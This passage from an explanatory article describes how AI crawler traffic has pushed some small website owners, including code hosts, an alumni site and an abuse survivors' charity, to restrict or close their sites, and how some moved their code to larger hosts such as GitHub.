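Sites other than code hosts are under pressure too. In the forum discussion *AI and older websites*, the owner of a small hosting company says a high school's alumni site used 10 GB of data in all of one July and 450 GB in the first three weeks of the next, even after many bots were blocked. In the same discussion, a board member of a charity for survivors of abuse says its volunteers are considering closing its website after twenty years. Their reasons also include hacking attempts and the risk that members' stories could leak, so AI crawlers are at most part of the cause.

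These accounts show that crawling has led some owners to withdraw pages from the public, but not how often this happens. They come mostly from programmers, whose sites are unusually expensive to crawl. Most of the closures were partial. The code is still available elsewhere, and Wernick gained a mailing list and a build service that his own server had lacked. But the public has lost independently run websites where anyone could read the code and its history in a browser.

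Their owners often moved to larger hosts, and Techdirt fears that charging for access would cause the same concentration. The projects from *Thank you, AI* are now on GitLab and GitHub, and koverstreet sent readers to a copy on GitHub while the code site was off. Wernick had set up his own server in 2018 because he was uneasy about Microsoft's purchase of GitHub. In 2021, Microsoft announced Copilot, an AI programming tool trained on code hosted on GitHub. A developer who moves to GitHub to escape AI crawlers no longer pays to serve them, but gives the code to a company that has already trained AI on its customers' work.
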